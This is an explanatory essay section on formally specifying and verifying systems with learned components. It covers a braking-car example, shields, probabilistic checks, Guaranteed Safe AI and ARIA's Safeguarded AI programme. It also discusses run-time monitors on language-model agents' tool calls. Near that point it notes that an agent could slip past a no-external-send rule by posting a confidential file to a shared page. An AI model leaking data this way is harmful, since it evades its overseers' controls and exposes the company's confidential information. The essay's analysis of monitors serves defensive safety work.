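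Certificates would solve this problem, as they did for SAT solvers. For the small network at the start of this section, a certificate could list the two cases and give a few multipliers that prove each one impossible. When s₂ ≤ 0, z = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1. Adding 2 times x₁ ≥ 0 and 1 times x₂ ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 1, which contradicts z < 0.5. When s₂ ≥ 0, z = 3x₂ + 1, and 3 times x₂ ≥ 0 leads to the same contradiction. A simple program could check the arithmetic with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. It would also have to check that s₁ is never negative.

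Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published another. A certificate must cover every case the verifier examined, so it grows with the amount of branching. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal.

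## Writing logical specifications for systems with learned components

A verifier can only check a property that somebody has written down. For many neural network tasks, nobody knows how to write the property that matters. Engineers work around this in several ways, each of which replaces the missing definition with something they can state in logic and relies on different assumptions.

### The missing definition

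Take a car that brakes by itself when its camera shows an obstacle. Let x be a camera image and f(x) the network's score for it, from 0 to 1. The car starts braking as soon as an image scores at least 0.5, and then keeps braking until it has stopped. The obvious specification for pedestrians is:

for every image x, if pedestrian(x) then f(x) ≥ 0.5

Everything in this formula has a precise meaning except pedestrian(x). To define it, an engineer would need a rule over pixel values that separates images with a pedestrian from those without one. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images. Even a million labelled photographs would leave pedestrian(x) undefined for nearly all of them. If somebody did write a correct rule, the car could use it in place of the network.

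A faster solver does not help here, because there is no complete query to give it.

In the examples below, the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The obstacle comes into the camera's range at 40 metres. The camera takes ten images a second, so the car travels 2 metres between images.

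### Properties of the network alone

Local robustness, which the previous section described, avoids the definition by starting from one photograph, x₀, that a person has labelled as showing a pedestrian:

for every image x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x) ≥ 0.5

The query contains one copy of the network, and the engineer needs a new query for every photograph.

Monotonicity means that the output never moves in the wrong direction when an input changes. It suits networks whose inputs have a clear meaning, unlike single pixels. Suppose a second network, g, chooses the braking force from the distance d and the speed v. A nearer obstacle should never lead to weaker braking:

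for all d, d′ and v, if d ≤ d′ then g(d, v) ≥ g(d′, v)

The solver receives two copies of g with the same speed and searches for a pair of distances that breaks the rule. A single proof covers every distance and speed in the permitted range. Better solvers and tighter bounds help directly with both kinds of query.

But both properties are weak. A network that never brakes is monotone because its output never changes. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image would stop the car on an empty road, yet it passes every robustness query of the kind above.

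Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who work on formal methods for AI, argue that robustness is more useful when it covers meaningful changes to a scene, such as a different time of day or colour of car. The verifier then needs a renderer, a program that turns such features into images, and it checks the renderer and the network together. How well the result applies to real scenes depends on how accurate the renderer is.

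### The whole system with the network in the loop

The purpose of the braking system is to avoid collisions, and that is easy to specify. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the requirement is:

□(d > 0)

The symbol □ comes from temporal logic and means "at every moment". The formula does not mention pedestrians, but the query now has to describe how the car, the camera and the network affect one another:

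| Part | Constraint at image t |
|---|---|
| Camera | xₜ = camera(dₜ, wₜ) |
| Network | the car brakes if and only if f(xₛ) ≥ 0.5 for some image s ≤ t |
| Car | the next distance and speed follow from dₜ, vₜ and whether the car brakes |
| Start | d₀ = 40 and v₀ = 20 |
| Negated property | dₜ ≤ 0 for some t |

Here wₜ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as the weather, the light and the pedestrian's clothes.

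Bounded model checking of a five-second drive needs 50 copies of the network. Seshia and colleagues have used networks with up to 60 million parameters for this kind of braking system. Fifty copies of the largest would contain 3 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

An invariant can reduce this to one copy. The car can stop in time as long as it starts braking more than 25 metres from the obstacle. Until it brakes, it travels 2 metres between images, so unless it is already braking, it takes exactly one image at a distance above 25 and up to 27 metres. It is therefore enough to prove:

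for every w, and every d with 25 < d ≤ 27, f(camera(d, w)) ≥ 0.5

Seshia and colleagues recommend this direction, from a requirement on the whole system to one on the network. It still requires the missing definition in another form, because the function camera(d, w) must produce every possible appearance of a pedestrian at that distance.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues studied a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. They trained a second network to generate the image the camera would take from a given position and heading. Joining the two networks reduced the inputs from 128 pixels to four numbers (position, heading and two for other variation in the image). Existing tools could then prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards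 the centre. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the team also measured how closely these matched the images in their data. A faster solver would allow larger images and finer analysis, but it could not show that the generator covers every image the camera could take.

Closed-loop analysis can also reveal failures that checks of a single decision miss. The usual ACAS Xu benchmark tests whether the collision-avoidance networks give suitable advice in one situation at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) instead followed the advice over time. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once and an intruder that flies straight, they found cases in which the two aircraft collide.

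### Assumed error rates

Another approach leaves the camera and the network out of the query, and puts an assumption about the network's errors in their place. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in any given image with probability at most q, whatever happened in the earlier images. The specification now sets a limit on the probability of a collision:

P(d reaches 0) ≤ 10⁻⁶

The car takes an image every 2 metres, starting 40 metres from the obstacle. The eighth image, at 26 metres, is the last one that leaves enough room to stop. A collision therefore requires eight misses in a row, which has a probability of at most q⁸. If q is 0.1, that is 10⁻⁸, so the system meets the specification even though the network misses the obstacle in one image in ten.

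A probabilistic model checker, a tool that calculates such probabilities from a description of a system's states, needs only a few dozen states for this example, regardless of the network's size. Solver speed is therefore hardly a limit, but the result is valid only if the assumption about q is true.

An average error rate is not enough to support it. Suppose the network misses 10 per cent of obstacles overall, but misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, perhaps those in dark clothes at night, in every image. The probability of a collision is then about 1 per cent, a million times the calculated figure. Both cases have the same average, so only tests that follow the same pedestrian through several images would reveal the difference.

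In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal and colleagues applied this approach to an aircraft on a taxiway. They ran the network on a representative set of images and counted how often it confused each position with another. These counts gave the probabilities for a small model that replaced both the camera and the network. Because a finite set of images can only give estimates of these probabilities, they calculated confidence intervals. They also tested run-time checks that filter out images on which the network is likely to be wrong.

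The method also applies outside vehicles. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project that uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to obtain numerical guarantees for AI in business processes.

### Monitors and shields

A monitor watches a system while it runs, and a shield can also override the network's decisions. Suppose the car has a radar that measures the distance to the obstacle with an error of at most 1 metre. Let r be the reading and v the speed. The shield applies the brakes, whatever the network does, if:

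r ≤ v²/16 + 0.1v + 1

The three terms are the stopping distance, the distance the car covers before the next reading, and the radar's error. At 20 metres per second they add up to 28 metres.

The specification is again □(d > 0). A suitable invariant is d > v²/16, which means that the car still has room to stop. There are two cases to check:

- If the shield does not brake, r is above the limit, so d is greater than v²/16 + 0.1v. The car covers at most 0.1v before the next reading, which leaves more than v²/16.
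- If the shield brakes, the remaining stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the car travels, so the car still has room to stop.

In this query the network's decision is a variable that may be true or false, so the proof holds for any network, however large or badly trained. The solver receives a few real variables and some multiplication, which is a very small problem by current standards.

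The proof assumes that the radar is accurate to 1 metre, that the brakes work as stated, that the obstacle does not move and that the network cannot make the car accelerate. Engineers can test such assumptions much more easily than they can define a pedestrian. However, the shield works only because distance and speed are enough to describe the danger. It cannot tell a pedestrian from a harmless object that reflects radar, so it may brake when it should not, and the specification allows this because it forbids collisions but does not require a comfortable journey.

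The general design combines a capable but unverified controller with a simpler backup. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called black-box simplex. The system verifies, a few steps ahead, that the capable controller will leave it in a state from which the backup can recover, so the engineer does not have to prove that the capable controller is always safe.

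### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a file, run a program or send an email. Software outside the model can check each call before it takes effect. A company might require that an agent never send anything outside the company after it has read a confidential file:

□(read_confidential → □ ¬send_external)

To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the agent has read such a file. It does not have to analyse the language model, which current verifiers are far from able to do.

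*AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, presents a language for rules of this kind. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In their tests, the rules prevented unsafe behaviour in over 90 per cent of cases with code-writing agents and stopped all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots. The checks took milliseconds.

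These are test results. A monitor that always enforces a rule can still allow harm that the rule does not cover. The rule above would not stop an agent from putting the file's contents on a shared page that outsiders can read, because doing so involves no call named `send_external`.

A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives a harder example. A program might send ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect. A rule forbidding all outside contact would be easy to write, but it would also prevent most useful work. The commenter contrasts the problem of specifying outside effects with proving that a program itself behaves as intended, which is much closer to what current methods can do.

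### Three proposals for verified AI

Seshia and colleagues divide the problem of verifying AI systems into five challenges. The table shows how each applies to the braking car, and its last column gives the likely effect of a faster solver.

| Challenge | In the braking car | Effect of a faster solver |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Describing road users, weather and camera images | Allows a more detailed model, but does not make it more accurate |
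| Writing the specification | Defining a pedestrian or a safe distance | None |
| Modelling the learned component | Representing a network with millions of parameters | Allows larger networks |
| Computational engines | Searching for a run that ends in a collision | Direct |
| Designing systems to be correct | Training the network or building the shield to fit the specification | Indirect, through quicker feedback |

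For the fourth challenge, they call for new kinds of engine as well as faster ones. Existing tools mostly produce yes-or-no results, while verifying AI systems often requires calculating probabilities or costs. They also point out that the general problem is undecidable. No algorithm can always determine whether a system that combines continuous motion with switches between modes will reach a given state, even if the equations of motion are linear.

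Seshia and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty with probabilities where data support them and leaving other behaviour open within limits. If an engineer allows other drivers to do anything at all, the verifier will always find an accident, but if the engineer assigns probabilities to their behaviour, the result depends on those probabilities.

Seshia is also one of the 17 authors of a more ambitious proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches for AI systems with a high degree of autonomy or general intelligence. According to Ammann, who is another of the authors, each approach has three components:

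- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a controller π, a world model M and a limit ε, a typical claim has the form:

P(harm, if π acts in M) ≤ ε

For the braking car, the world model consists of the rules for motion and the assumptions about the radar, and the specification is □(d > 0). The proposal applies the same scheme to much more capable AI systems, whose outputs would reach the world only after passing the verifier. Ammann adds that developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems, which would spread the work of creating them.

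Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the check into hardware. A machine would run a program only if it carried a valid proof that it meets a specification. They extend this to physical actions through "provable contracts", which require secure hardware to check compliance before a device acts. A drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesiser would not start, without the required proof. The AI system that produced the proof could be untrustworthy, because the machine would rely only on the proof checker, which can be very small. They mention a 300-line checker for the MetaMath library.

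### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson's main objection is that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this gave no guarantee about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which about 80 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions came from causes other than software.

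Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model can still support a sound conclusion if it is a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows everything that could really happen, and possibly more. The engineer of the braking car, for example, does not have to know the exact grip of the road. If the brakes always slow the car by between 6 and 9 metres per second every second, a proof that uses 6 covers the whole range. The stopping distance in the proof rises from 25 to about 33 metres.

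Such a model is hard to keep useful. If the road may be icy and the brakes may slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, the stopping distance is 200 metres. A car that can see 40 metres ahead would then have to stay below about 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. With more unknowns, the only provably safe action may be not to drive at all. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Another asks how anyone could produce one for human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI system does not manipulate people. Ammann's best examples are physical systems with well-understood limits, so her reply is much more convincing for brakes than for human psychology.

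Ammann also says that engineers often need to model only one level of detail. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, but adding three springs made the simulation good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this simplification had no proven limit on its error. The example is therefore evidence that simple models can work well in practice, but it doesn't establish that they can support a proof.

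In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied differently, arguing that the known laws of physics cover all ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He added that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another participant objected that people choose the approximations connecting basic physics to everyday objects case by case, with the help of experiments. Nobody could have predicted from the basic theory alone how water freezes under pressure. Omohundro's point about design seems more useful than his point about physics, because a design like the shield can make a proof easy, while complete knowledge of the laws of physics would not supply a model of a busy street that a solver could handle.

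Dickson considers biology even less tractable. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that a DNA sequence is safe before a machine makes it. Dickson argues that this would require simulating the human body over years. He notes that in 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of about 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Greater computing power would help with the simulation, but a better SAT solver would not. A narrower specification avoids the need for a simulation. A machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could try to prove that it never makes anything on the list, though such a proof would not cover new pathogens.

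He also argues that researchers could not collect the initial data for such a simulation. A Google project mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. To show that a quantity stays below a limit, engineers often need to know the starting values only within a range, as with the radar reading that may be wrong by 1 metre. This works if they know which quantities matter and how to measure them, but they may know neither for a new virus or a persuasive message.

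According to Dickson, supporters of guaranteed safe AI promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the Safeguarded AI programme, replied that the approach does not depend on this, because a specification can itself include the probability of harm. Ammann distinguishes several kinds of guarantee:

| Kind of guarantee | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|
| True or false | The brakes and the accelerator never operate together |
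| Proven limit | The probability of a collision is at most 10⁻⁶ |
| Convergence | The calculated limit becomes correct if the computation runs for long enough |

The last kind is the weakest, because the figure may still be wrong when the computation stops, but it also benefits most directly from faster computation. The reply answers the charge that these researchers promise perfection. But a proven limit of 10⁻⁶ applies only to the model and does not include the probability that the model is wrong.

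Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather list the threats and examine each one directly. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. She would also use a run-time monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a more cautious mode if they differ. The commenter who called useful overapproximations "risible" supports monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is too strong, since a guarantee that depends on assumptions is a good reason to monitor them. However, a monitor may detect a false assumption too late if the first sign of it is an accident.

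Dickson also doubts that AI will help with modelling soon enough. He accepts that it is likely to improve proof search, but sees little evidence that it can produce complete models of physics or biology, fields that experts have already spent millions of hours modelling. Ammann expects AI tools to speed up modelling as well, and calls this a key point of disagreement. Progress in automatic proof since then supports their shared view that AI would improve proof search, but doesn't settle whether it will help with modelling soon enough.

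Finally, even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one the user has, and better solvers would not fix this. A buyer cannot easily confirm that a synthesiser's circuits match the verified design, or that the chatbot behind a website is the one in the proof. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection. Secure hardware of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose would reduce the problem, but somebody would still have to inspect the hardware. In her plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann now treats how to match systems to their proofs as an open research question.

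### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple set it up, and Ammann later succeeded him as director. It has run since mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an output through only after verification. The planners hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has changed considerably:

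| Part | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded to cover software, hardware and other fields |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | AI for energy networks, clinical trials and similar physical systems | Main focus moved to cybersecurity |

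In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the cancellation. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon arrive anyway. He added that the selection would probably have ended without a successful team.

Most of the work ARIA has reported so far is groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. In one of the early application projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. The early projects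 will run to their planned end, but ARIA dropped the larger second round of projects on physical systems.

The newest part of the programme consists of eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's continuing call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, use AI to write proofs about security software, and hand each verified system to a separate team that tries to break it. This tests the assumptions as well as the proof, since an attacker may exploit something the specification left out.

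ARIA does not list a finished system with a verified learned component among the programme's results, although individual teams may have published their own work. The choice of cybersecurity also avoids much of the problem described at the start of this section. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall, which filters traffic between computers according to written rules. People can define a forbidden connection far more precisely than they can define a pedestrian. AI would help write the code and the proof, but the finished firewall need not contain a neural network.

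The programme's leaders do not expect faster proof search to remove the need for human judgment. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her 2026 letter about the cybersecurity call, Ammann writes that finding the right specification and assumptions for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Her revised plan states that as AI systems take over more of the proof work, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these most carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable.
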